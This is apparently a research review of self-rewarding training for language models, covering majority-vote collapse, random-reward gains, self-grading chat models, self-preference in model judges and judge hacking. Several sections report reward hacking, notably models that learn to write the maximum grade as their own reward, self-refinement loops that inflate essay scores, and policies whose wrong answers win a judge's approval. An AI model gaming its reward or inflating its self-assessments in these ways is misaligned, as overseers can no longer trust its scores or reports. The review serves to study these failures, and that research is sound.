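The evidence is still thin because it comes from only seven models. In the fast runs, three collapsed after 14 to 22 steps and the other four after 112 to 195. A gap that large can produce a strong correlation even if the measure ranks models poorly within each group. It would be more useful to know whether the measure helps choose between two promising candidates from the same family.

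Training on majority votes requires no labels (true answers), but calculating reward accuracy does, because it compares the vote-based reward with the true one. A developer without labels would have to detect collapse by some other sign, such as a reward close to 1 while the model gives the same answer to unrelated problems. The predictive value of that sign would need a separate test.

### Are the early gains real?

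Supporters of self-supplied rewards can reply that a later collapse does not cancel an earlier improvement, because a developer can stop training before the collapse and keep the better model. On MATH-12K, moreover, the model that Shafayat and colleagues trained on votes did not collapse during the run, and it gained about as much as one trained on true answers.

Part of such an improvement comes from making a single response as good as a vote among many. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the test problems, without their answers, and compared its 32-response vote with the untrained model's. The trained model's vote was only modestly better, so voting with the untrained model already gave most of the benefit. The training is still useful in practice, because a model that needs one response instead of 32 uses much less compute.

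*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on the MATH-500 test by about 21 percentage points. Even rewarding incorrect answers raised it by about 24 points, compared with about 27 for majority-vote training and 29 for training on true answers.

Majority voting beat random rewards by only about 6 points on this test, so most of its improvement could have occurred with a reward that contained no information about the answers. Shafayat and colleagues used the same model for their main experiments, so its early progress there is weak evidence that the model was learning from the votes which answers were right.

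Random rewards can improve a model, even though on average they should favour no response over any other. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a standard part of the training program that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. In their analysis, clipping affects some tokens more than others, which creates a slight bias towards text the policy was already likely to produce. Random rewards can therefore produce a form of sharpening too.

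In Qwen2.5-Math, this sharpening strengthened a habit of reasoning in computer code without running it. The share of responses that did this rose from about 65% to over 90% during training, including training with spurious rewards. The model was more accurate when it reasoned this way, so strengthening the habit improved its score. Random rewards often failed to help models from the Llama and OLMo families, which did not have the same useful habit.

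Even given this result, the model does answer more test questions correctly, which benefits a user whatever the cause. The result also cannot explain every case, since the further-trained Llama model in the experiments by He and colleagues improved before it collapsed. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, majority voting beat random rewards by 6 points, so the votes may have contributed something.

Comparing a model trained on a self-supplied reward with the untrained model measures the combined effect of the reward and the training procedure, and on a Qwen model the procedure alone may account for much of the gain. To find out what the votes or confidence scores contribute, researchers also need to train the same model on the same problems with random rewards, and preferably repeat the comparison on a model from another family.

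## Why does collapse appear with many training problems and not with few?

Majority-vote training that collapses on a large set of problems can stay stable on a small one. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO containing 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems. Every run made 600 updates with 32 problems in each, so only the number of distinct problems varied. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the majority-vote reward rose while accuracy fell. Across three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

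The stable runs also repeated each problem the most. In 600 updates, a model sees each of 32 problems 600 times, but each of 16,384 problems only about once. He et al. suggest that a small set causes local overfitting, in which the model memorises answers to particular problems and its general behaviour hardly changes. As evidence, they report a KL divergence from the reference policy of 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 problems, and about twice that with 512. The collapse may have caused this gap, rather than the reverse, because a collapsed policy has by definition moved away from the reference. Local overfitting also doesn't explain why the boundary falls between 128 and 512 problems.

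### Small sets with wrong votes

He and colleagues tested whether small sets are stable because their votes happen to be right. They picked 32 problems on which the untrained model's vote was wrong and more than 40% of its 64 samples agreed on the wrong answer. They trained the model on these problems with fresh 8-sample votes. After the first 100 steps, none of the votes matched the right answer, yet the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved.

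This run had no random-reward control, which matters for a Qwen model, so the votes may have contributed nothing to the improvement. But the result is consistent with the single-problem runs, in which training on a wrong answer could also improve other answers.

He et al. conclude that self-supplied rewards are safe for test-time training, where a model trains on the unlabelled questions it has to answer, because there are usually few of these questions. When they trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then levelled off on those problems and on AIME 2024.

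"Safe" here means only that the model avoids a general collapse. If the test had consisted of only the 32 problems with wrong votes, the model would have scored close to zero. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports this kind of failure in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on AIME 2025. Nearly all the model's votes were wrong, and its answers became almost unanimous while validation accuracy fell to zero.

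### How one problem sharpens

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of dataset size by the parameters that problems share. The theory in this preprint starts with a single problem that has two possible answers, + and −. Let p be the probability of + and z its log-odds, ln[p / (1 − p)]. With the majority-vote reward and three samples per vote, the average update to z is proportional to

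F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The factor 2p − 1 comes from the vote. A + response is in the majority unless the other two responses are both −, so its probability of being in the majority is 1 − (1 − p)². For a − response, the probability is 1 − p², and the difference is 2p − 1. The factor p(1 − p) makes the updates shrink as the policy becomes certain. F is positive when + is the more likely answer and negative when − is, which gives the usual sharpening.

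F is largest when p is about 0.79, which corresponds to z = ln(2 + √3), or about 1.32. As the model becomes more confident on a problem, sharpening on that problem speeds up until this point and then slows down.

### A direction that all problems share

Ding next considers N problems and gives problem i the log-odds zᵢ = uᵢ + λv. The parameter uᵢ affects only that problem, while v affects all of them. In a language model, v could stand for a preference for a particular number or answer format. The coupling λ sets how strongly v moves each problem. Since each update averages over problems, the expected change per update is

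change in zᵢ = (η / N) · F(zᵢ) + η · λ² · (average of F over all problems)

where η is the learning rate. The first term is the problem's own sharpening. It is divided by N because each problem receives a smaller share of the training as the set grows. The second term is not divided by N, because v collects the signal from every problem. The coupling is squared because it affects both how much the problems move v and how much v moves the problems.

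Suppose half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, all equally strongly, so their effects on v cancel. Then a few chance votes shift every problem slightly towards +. The problems that lean towards + become more confident, and the others become less confident. If all of them are still undecided, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79, the first group now has a larger effect on v than the second, and the shift grows. If p is outside that range for all of them, the second group has the larger effect, and the shift shrinks.

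### The critical number of problems

Whether the model collapses depends on how far the shift grows before the problems leave this uncertain range. Adding problems does not slow the shift, but it does slow each problem's own sharpening, which gives the shift more time. If every problem starts with log-odds of size a, dividing one rate by the other and integrating gives

total growth of the shift = exp(λ²NG), with G = ln[F* / F(a)]

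where F* ≈ 0.096 is the largest value of F. Collapse begins when the shift is large enough to flip the problems that lean the other way. For an initial chance shift of size δ, the critical number of problems is roughly

N_c = ln(1 / δ) / (λ²G)

In Ding's simulations, collapse begins when λ²NG reaches about 2.6. If every problem starts at a = 0.5, the policy gives its preferred answer 62% of the time, F(a) is 0.058, and G is about 0.51. With λ = 0.2, collapse should then begin at around 127 problems.

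| Number of problems | λ²NG | Growth of the shared shift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.66 | 1.9 times |
| 127 | 2.6 | 14 times |
| 512 | 10.5 | 37,000 times |

The last figure only indicates scale, because the formula assumes a small shift and the problems flip long before the shift grows that large. Doubling λ to 0.4 cuts the critical number to about 32. It is a coincidence that 127 is close to the boundary He and colleagues found, because λ = 0.2 is an illustrative choice and nobody has measured the coupling in their model.

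### Simulations

Ding tested the formula by simulating the sampling, voting and updates, starting with a majority answer that was correct on 80% of problems. A run counted as collapsed if more than three-quarters of the problems ended with the same answer. In collapsed runs, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, which is chance level for two balanced answers.

The formula roughly predicted the simulated threshold, which was about 100 problems at λ = 0.2, compared with the 127 calculated above. As λ rose from 0.035 to 0.28, the simulated threshold fell from 5,750 problems to 60. This is slightly faster than 1/λ², partly because a stronger coupling also makes the initial shift due to chance larger.

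Initial confidence had a large effect. When every problem started outside the uncertain range, no answers changed, even in runs ten times longer than usual. With λ = 0.1, the threshold was 536 problems when all of them started at a = 0.5, but about 14,700 when 30% started at 0.3 and the rest at a confident 2.0. This could explain why Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse on the 12,000 fairly easy problems of MATH-12K, or on the easiest third of DAPO. It also fits the finding that base models whose initial output was more varied collapsed earlier.

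In the simulation, using more samples per vote raised the threshold, from 548 problems with 3 samples to 1,557 with 16. He et al., by contrast, found that more samples brought collapse sooner. Their model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, but lasted the full epoch with 8 or fewer. The two results are compatible because a larger vote also speeds up sharpening, and DAPO may have too many problems for the higher threshold to matter.

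### Tests on a small Transformer

Ding then trained two-layer Transformers (the type of network used in language models) to compare two sums. The input is six digits, and the right answer is + if the first three add up to more than the last three. After brief training with labels, the networks were 82% to 92% accurate. From then on, Ding trained them only on majority votes.

One ordinary network collapsed in none of six runs with 16 problems and in all six with 512 or more. Making its initial answers more random increased collapses across all set sizes from 29 of 42 runs to 37.

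In a second design, Ding removed the shared direction by running the network on each input and on a copy with its two halves swapped, then subtracting one output from the other. Any change that raises both outputs by the same amount cancels out. None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed, even with 2,048 problems. But the design nearly guarantees this result, because a network that answers + to one input must answer − to the swapped one, so it cannot give the same answer to every possible input.

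Restoring the shared direction is a better test. Ding added an adjustable output bias, which moves all answers together and so makes a stock answer possible again, and varied its strength. Training collapsed to a stock answer in 132 of 168 runs at the weakest setting and in 335 of 336 runs at the two stronger settings.

Ding also tried to prevent collapse with a marginal-entropy bonus, an extra reward for a balanced mix of + and − across each batch. In the simulations, a weight of at least 0.5 prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, the same weights prevented collapse to a single answer in all 24 runs, but accuracy still fell to chance. The network gave a balanced mix of confident answers that followed an arbitrary rule, so varied answers don't prove that a model is still doing the task. Ding attributes this failure to other shared directions, which shift the answers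 to many problems together without upsetting the overall balance.

### How far does the theory apply?

The formula is less reliable for networks than for the simulated model. In a network, learning one problem can also strengthen the preferred answers to others. This protects against collapse by moving those answers out of the uncertain range sooner. Ding measured the harmful and protective coupling before reward training and used them to predict the outcome for 154 combinations of network, settings and set size. The predictions matched the majority outcome in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have matched it in 73%. They were better at ranking the risk, mainly because they identified the networks with no shared direction.

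When the formula was wrong, it mostly underestimated the risk of collapse. For one network it predicted almost no growth in the shared shift, yet 17 of that network's 42 runs collapsed. In some networks the protective coupling weakened during training, but this does not explain every error.

The theory also assumes that all problems draw on the same short list of answers, with preferences spread evenly across it. Mathematics problems have many possible answers, and "1" may start out as a rare one. Ding did not test the theory on a pretrained language model, so its explanation for the threshold that He and colleagues found remains a hypothesis.

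*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real language models. Hwang and colleagues used majority votes to train models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with ten options. When they trained on each question separately, the model's initial favourite answer won 83% of the time. When they trained on 64 questions together, it won 68% of the time, close to the 67% they had calculated from the model's gradients before training. Problems therefore influence one another through shared parameters, even in a set small enough to count as safe in the experiments by He and colleagues. But the answers were single letters and no set had more than 64 questions, so these results do not test the critical number.

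Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, find that sharing can also help. In typical batches, a problem's own vote accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The errors from wrong votes pointed in almost unrelated directions and largely cancelled, while the useful parts of the updates added up. Wilson and colleagues therefore recommend fresh, varied problems and warn that errors may build up when a model trains repeatedly on the same ones. That advice seems to conflict with the stable runs on 32 problems, in which the model saw each problem 600 times.

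Their findings are easier to reconcile with Ding's theory, in which a shared bias starts small and grows. From steps 3 to 11 of one run, the votes' errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. The votes' errors therefore had a small common component, but the measurements ended too early to show whether it would grow enough to cause a collapse.

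## What happened when chat models graded their own replies?

A model can grade its own open-ended replies, such as a letter of complaint, which majority voting cannot score. In 2024, Yuan and colleagues built the first well-known model trained on its own grades. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 as an outside grader, and it rated each self-trained version above the one before. The replies also more than doubled in length, which makes the improvement hard to interpret.

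### Two rounds of self-graded training

Yuan and colleagues started with Llama 2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter Meta model trained only to predict text. They made three successive versions of it, but used self-graded replies to train only the second and third.

The first version of the model was trained on 3,200 examples of good replies and 1,630 examples of grading. Both sets were based on Open Assistant, a public collection of requests with human-written replies that people had ranked. Open Assistant has no written grades, so Yuan and colleagues had a model write the justifications and scores, and kept those that agreed with the human ranking.

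To train the second version of the model, the first version wrote four replies to each new request and graded each reply three times. The marking scheme had five points, covering relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The replies with the highest and lowest average grades formed a DPO pair, unless those averages tied. The second version then wrote and graded the replies used to train the third.

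| Version | New training data | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average reply length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human-written replies and grading examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| 2 | 3,964 pairs graded by version 1 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| 3 | 6,942 pairs graded by version 2 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's replies with GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 requests. On a separate set of 256 requests, the third version won 62.5% of its comparisons against a model trained only on the human-written replies, lost 9.8%, and tied the rest.

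Yuan and colleagues hoped that the model would become a better judge as it trained, and its agreement with human rankings did improve, but most of the improvement came from human data. The model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs before it saw any grading examples. Those examples added 13.6 percentage points, and the two self-graded rounds together added 3.0.

The wording of the grading prompt mattered even more. Agreement was only 26.6% when the prompt described five levels of quality instead of points to add up. Agreement this far below one half probably means many replies received the same score.

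### Longer replies and weaker test scores

Model judges tend to favour long replies, so some of the higher win rate may reflect length rather than quality, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. Three of them also compared replies to 50 requests without knowing which model wrote each one. Like GPT-4, they judged later versions to be better, but people can favour length too.

Between the first version and the third, scores fell by 1.7 to 4.4 points on four of the five tests with known answers in the paper's main results. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, went from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues call these scores roughly stable and suggest that the training requests had little to do with the tests. The losses are too small to count as a collapse, but the GPT-4 win rate did not reflect them.

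Claude 2, an outside model from Anthropic, also helped decide when to stop each round. Every 200 training steps, it compared the latest replies with those from the previous checkpoint. Stopping this way kept the best point of each round, so it could have hidden a later decline. Claude 2 was not an external anchor, and neither was the small labelled sample that Shafayat and colleagues used for early stopping.

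Yuan and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. They expect the improvement to level off in practice and leave open whether reward hacking can occur in their method.

### Grading the grades

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* trains the model to write better replies, but does not reward it for grading them better. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a reward for better grading. The researchers first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, on the same kind of human-derived grading examples. In each round, the model wrote seven replies to every request and graded each reply 11 times. Then, as a "meta-judge", it compared pairs of its own gradings of the same reply. The researchers used the best and worst gradings as a preference pair to train the model as a judge.

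The method also limits length. It treats replies with nearly the top grade as equally good and picks the shortest as the winner. For example, if the best grade is 4.8 and the worst is 3.8, then under the final round's setting the winner is the shortest reply graded 4.4 or higher, and the loser is the longest reply graded 4.2 or lower.

After four rounds, replies averaged about 2,000 characters, only slightly more than at the start. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which now corrected statistically for length, rose from 25.5% to 39.4%. The same training without the meta-judge reached 35.5%. This is some of the best evidence for the original method, because it shows that self-graded training can raise GPT-4's ratings of a different model without making its replies much longer.

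The evidence for the meta-judge is weaker. On Arena-Hard, a test with more difficult requests, the meta-judge raised the final score from 27.3% to 29.1%, but each score has a margin of error of about 2 points. On pairs of replies from the original Llama model, the trained judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original model. Agreement with human rankings rose at first, but the gain did not last through the later rounds.

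After two rounds of judge training, the average grade for replies from the original Llama model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. The meta-judge's choices can explain the rise. The meta-judge chose the more generous of two gradings 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second, and each of those choices trained the judge to grade more generously. Better writing cannot explain the rise, because the original model wrote all the replies.

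This drift need not change which replies win, because DPO uses only the order of the grades. Adding 0.6 to every grade would leave the preference pairs the same. But grades cannot go above 5, and as they bunch near the top, the judge becomes less able to tell good replies from very good ones. The meta-judge also developed a strong preference for whichever grading it read first. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and say this position bias prevented further improvement in the third.

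### When the grade is the reward

A model has a much stronger incentive to inflate its grades when training rewards the grade directly. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Wireheading means taking control of a reward signal instead of doing the task. Each model answered a question and then wrote a grade between 0 and 1, which became its reward. Training adjusted the probability of both the answer and the grade.

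In this arrangement, a model that always writes "1" receives the maximum reward for any answer, including nonsense. An honest grade earns a lower reward unless the answer is perfect. The model can find this degenerate solution without learning anything about the task.

Africa and Ting compared this reward with ROUGE, an outside score that measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. The task was to summarize news articles in one sentence. After 500 updates, the self-graded Llama model's reward was about 0.95, while its ROUGE score stayed at about 0.05. A copy trained on ROUGE scored about 0.20.

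Another copy of the model still wrote grades, but its reward depended only on ROUGE. Its grades were about 0.55 higher than its ROUGE scores, while the gap under self-reward was about 0.92. A good summary can use different words from the reference and get a low ROUGE score, so the gap of 0.55 does not mean that the model greatly overrated its work. The difference between the two copies is better evidence of overrating, since both wrote grades but only one was rewarded for raising them.

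The effect was much smaller, with a gap of about 0.20, when the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Inflated grades also did not always ruin performance. On simple arithmetic, the Mistral model inflated its grades but still answered about 75% of the problems correctly.

Self-rewarding training with DPO largely avoids this shortcut. Yuan and colleagues' method uses preference pairs to train the model's replies and never rewards the text of a grade. Adding a meta-judge partly reintroduces the shortcut, because the model then trains on grades it selected itself.

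### Essays graded in a loop

Scores can also diverge from human judgment when the model isn't being trained. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model both write and grade college application essays. The model graded a student's essay and suggested changes, then rewrote the essay and graded the new version, making five rewrites in total. Its parameters stayed the same throughout, so any change in its behaviour came from the growing text in its prompt.

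Researchers ran this loop on 23 essays with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model received the same grading instructions as the 23 human annotators, who were all native English speakers with humanities backgrounds. Three annotators graded each essay, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5, the model's scores and the human scores started close together. The model's scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Pan and colleagues show the gap in charts but do not state its size. The model and the annotators agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, human scores stopped improving after one rewrite or declined in the later ones.

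A sample essay in the paper illustrates the problem. The model gave the student's original version 29 out of 50, the first rewrite 38 and the second 43. The mark for detail rose from 5 to 8 after the first rewrite, although that rewrite mostly replaced words and added almost no detail. The second rewrite ended with two new sentences about the value of trust and inspiration. On the third attempt, the model left the text unchanged but lowered the total to 40, so the grades were also noisy.

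Pan and colleagues then varied how many earlier rounds the model received in each role. When the writer and the judge received the same number, the judge's scores clearly exceeded the human ones, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. Prompt length alone cannot explain the difference, because in the unequal settings one role received more text than either did in the one-round setting. Pan and colleagues suggest that the same history leads the writer and the judge to misinterpret the instructions in the same way.

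When a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 graded each essay without its history, its scores stayed close to the human ones, which supports this explanation. The judge in self-rewarding training also sees one reply at a time, so the essay experiment does not show that such training will inflate scores in the same way. The experiment applies more directly to software in which a model repeatedly revises its own work.

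GPT-4 had a smaller gap, and human scores for its later essays were rising. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in more than size, and two models are too few to establish a trend. More recent measurements of self-preference also give little reason to expect that greater ability makes a judge impartial.

### Do models prefer their own writing?

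Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text higher than the text deserves. It is hard to measure because a strong model should often prefer its own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a model's scores for its own replies with scores from reference judges. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses questions with known answers. It reports that stronger models prefer their own answers more, but that these answers are often better. The unjustified preference was most persistent on questions the model had answered badly.

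A judge may wrongly prefer its own response for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, and will sometimes choose its own by chance. To separate this kind of error from self-preference, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took the cases where a judge's own response was worse than a competitor's. They replaced the judge's response with an equally unsuccessful one from a third model and asked the judge to choose again. They defined self-preference as the extra support the judge gave its own bad response compared with the replacement.

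On AlpacaEval requests, for example, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior replies an average probability of 37.6%, only 4.9 points more than the roughly 32.7% it gave other models' inferior replies. Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues found that just 10.4% of the self-preference measured by earlier methods exceeded the control. They also repeated a 2024 experiment on news summaries, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supported their own inferior summaries about 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior summaries.

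This result overturns much of the earlier evidence, but some bias remains. On AlpacaEval, the excess was near zero for Qwen2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and rose to 11.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. It was 22.9 points for Google's Gemma-2-9B. Roytburg and colleagues used other language models to judge which reply to these open-ended requests was better, so any mistakes those models made also affect the control.

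In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied rubrics, which break a grade into yes-or-no criteria. They used programming problems for which a computer could check every verdict. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the program itself as when an unrelated model had. Such errors were rare, since 97% of all GPT-5's verdicts were correct. The bias remained when they compared programs of similar difficulty, except among the easiest ones. This suggests that hard-to-judge programs explain only part of the bias.

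Pombal and colleagues also tested 12 models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by people. They compared each model's scores with the majority verdict of a five-model panel and corrected for general leniency. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100, and Gemma-3-4B gave itself 10.9. Pombal and colleagues describe a clear pattern of self-preference, but five of the 12 models gave themselves slightly lower scores than expected. Three of those five voted on the panel, which pulls their measured bias towards zero. The safest conclusion is that self-preference can be large in some models and absent in others.

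In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every model ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when names were hidden. Showing the names made the bias about 8% smaller. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues also removed differences in writing style by having ten models judge sets of story rules taken from a shared list. Without names, the models showed no preference for their own choices. When labels named an author, the models gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to the others, whether or not the labels were true.

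The two studies disagree about the effect of names, perhaps because their tasks differ so much. Both fit the idea that, in ordinary text, much of the preference comes from features of the writing, which remain when the name is removed.

### Does self-preference affect training?

When a model compares only its own replies, a general preference for its own text doesn't change which reply wins. If the model adds half a point to everything it writes, grades of 4.0 and 3.6 become 4.5 and 4.1, and the first reply still wins. Self-preference can distort self-rewarding training only if it favours some of the model's replies more than others.

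A judge may favour the replies most typical of the model. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) makes a similar assumption in its mathematical theory, where the reward is the logarithm of a reply's probability under the current policy. A self-judge like this would amount to a certainty reward, and training would sharpen the policy towards its most probable replies. But a written grade can depend on many other things. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related more to a judge's ability to recognise its own output, and to the length of that output, than to how probable the text was. Their finding fits the longer replies in the original self-rewarding experiment better than it fits the theory's assumption.

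Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they did not train any models. They found that a majority vote among models from different families reduced the bias without removing it. If such a panel were used in training, any fixed outside judges on it would be a form of external anchor.

### Longer runs and independent graders

More recent experiments confirm that self-grading can work over a limited training run. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on open-ended questions. The model did nearly as well on four benchmarks when it judged its own answers as when much larger models judged them. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) also reports gains on HealthBench from a model that checks its own replies against rubrics, though only in medicine. The rubrics are a partial external check,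 because the model cannot change the criteria but still decides whether a reply meets them.

An outside reward can work less well than self-judging. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tested a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model in place of the self-judge, and the win rate after one round was 24.6%, compared with 27.9% for the paper's own method. The researchers suspect that the reward model favoured long replies.

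Longer training can reverse an early gain even when the reward model never changes. Guerreiro (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained models for creative writing and counselling with a separate preference reward model. The reward model's scores rose continuously, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined, and habits that the reward model favoured spread to most replies. Because the models did not judge themselves, the study does not show how quickly self-rewarding training would fail, but it does make two or four rounds of improvement weak evidence about what a longer run would do. The CREAM method is designed to make repeated self-rewarding rounds more reliable.

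A longer run would also need a better measure of quality. GPT-4 graded most of the chat results from 2024, and it may share some of the self-judge's biases, such as favoring longer replies. If training exploits a shared bias, both scores will rise. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes evaluation as a central challenge for tasks without checkable answers, although it found that rubrics made every group of judges it tested more resistant to reward hacking. Human graders can provide an independent measure, but the largest human comparison here, in the essay experiment, involved no training. Questions with known answers allow a stricter check. On such questions, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that a self-judge's approval can rise while accuracy stays the same.

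## Does a self-judge reward correct answers or convincing ones?

A self-judge can reward wrong answers almost as readily as right ones if the wrong answers look convincing. Zhou showed this in a 2026 preprint by training a model on its own verdicts on its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers that the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%.

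### Zhou's hidden answer check

In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered questions from GSM8K. Zhou switched off its usual step-by-step reasoning and told it to return only a final answer and a "trace" of its working. If the model writes the answer first, it has to choose a number before working anything out, which would help explain its low accuracy. The same model solves 93% of these problems when it can reason step by step.

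The model then judged its own answers. It received the question, the final answer and the trace, but no answer key, and returned a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 or higher counting as acceptance. The grading prompt included instructions to be strict and to solve the problem independently. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, and an accepted and a rejected answer to the same question formed a preference pair for DPO.

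Zhou measured real accuracy by comparing the model's final answers with the correct numbers on 1,319 separate test questions. This check never appeared in a prompt or affected training, so it was not an external anchor.

A control run used the same DPO training but chose the preference pairs by comparing answers with the answer key. Acceptance did not inflate, which suggests that the self-judge's verdicts caused the inflation, not DPO. Accuracy stayed flat in the control too. Flat accuracy is therefore weak evidence against the self-judge, since even a perfect reward barely improved accuracy in such a short run. The rise in the self-judge's acceptance without a gain in accuracy is stronger evidence against it.

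### How large can the gap become?

The difference between acceptance and accuracy has a simple upper limit. Let a be the policy's accuracy, t the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the judge's false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The overall acceptance rate is

J = a · t + (1 − a) · f

and subtracting the accuracy gives the gap:

J − a = (1 − a) · f − a · (1 − t)

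The gap reaches its maximum of 1 − a when the judge accepts every answer, so that t and f both equal 1.

In Zhou's main experiment, an accuracy of 0.20 limits the gap to 0.80, and the actual gap rose from about 0.52 before training to 0.74 afterwards. The formula also implies that the false-positive rate f is at least the gap divided by 1 − a, so the judge must have accepted at least 65% of the wrong answers before training and at least 92% afterwards.

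Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but no experiment could violate it, because a judge cannot accept more than 100% of the answers. The bound still helps identify risky situations. If a policy is right 95% of the time, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy cannot exceed 0.05, even if the judge accepts every answer, whereas for a policy that is right 20% of the time the gap can reach 0.80.

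Zhou repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of four sizes, using 128 of the test questions and averaging three runs per size.

| Parameters | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Acceptance after | Gap after | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 4 billion | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 8 billion | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
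| 14 billion | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.61 |

Starting with a more careful judge did not help. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model accepted 44% of wrong answers, while the other three models accepted 61% to 67%. After training, that model came closest of the four to the largest possible gap.

Suppressing the model's reasoning exaggerates these results compared with ordinary use. When Zhou let the model reason normally, the gap was only about 0.09 to 0.13. With that gap, the judge still accepts about ten more answers per hundred than are correct, but there are far fewer mistakes for it to accept when the policy is usually right.

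Inflation also does not always occur. Zhou repeated the main experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. In three of five runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, and the gap grew from 0.41 to between 0.56 and 0.63. The other two runs, which differed only in random seed, showed no inflation. In the inflated runs, answers became longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%.

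### Judges that training does not change

Zhou's model seems to have learned to exploit more than its own weaknesses as a judge. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families accepted many of the errors it accepted from itself, and a larger Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters accepted 77% of them. Training a Qwen policy on verdicts from a Llama judge still left a gap of about 0.40.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) independently tested judges that were separate from the policy and whose parameters stayed fixed. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and unlike Zhou's policy they wrote out their solutions. Each judge read a problem and a solution, then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes".

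Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy on unseen problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points. The judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. With a small Qwen judge, the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% while acceptance rose from 68% to 100%. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the same policy's accuracy ended where it began, and acceptance rose from 47% to 58%.

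Wang also trained on the true answers, which raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points. That policy could evidently learn from this amount of training, so the judges' rewards caused its lack of progress under them. The smaller policy made no detectable progress with either kind of reward, so its flat results are as ambiguous as Zhou's.

The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, then added them to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer.

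Accuracy during training could also be misleading. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's accuracy on randomly sampled responses rose by 23 points in 50 steps, but its accuracy when it always chose the most likely next token barely changed. Most of the apparent progress therefore came from sharpening, in which the policy puts more probability on responses it already favored.

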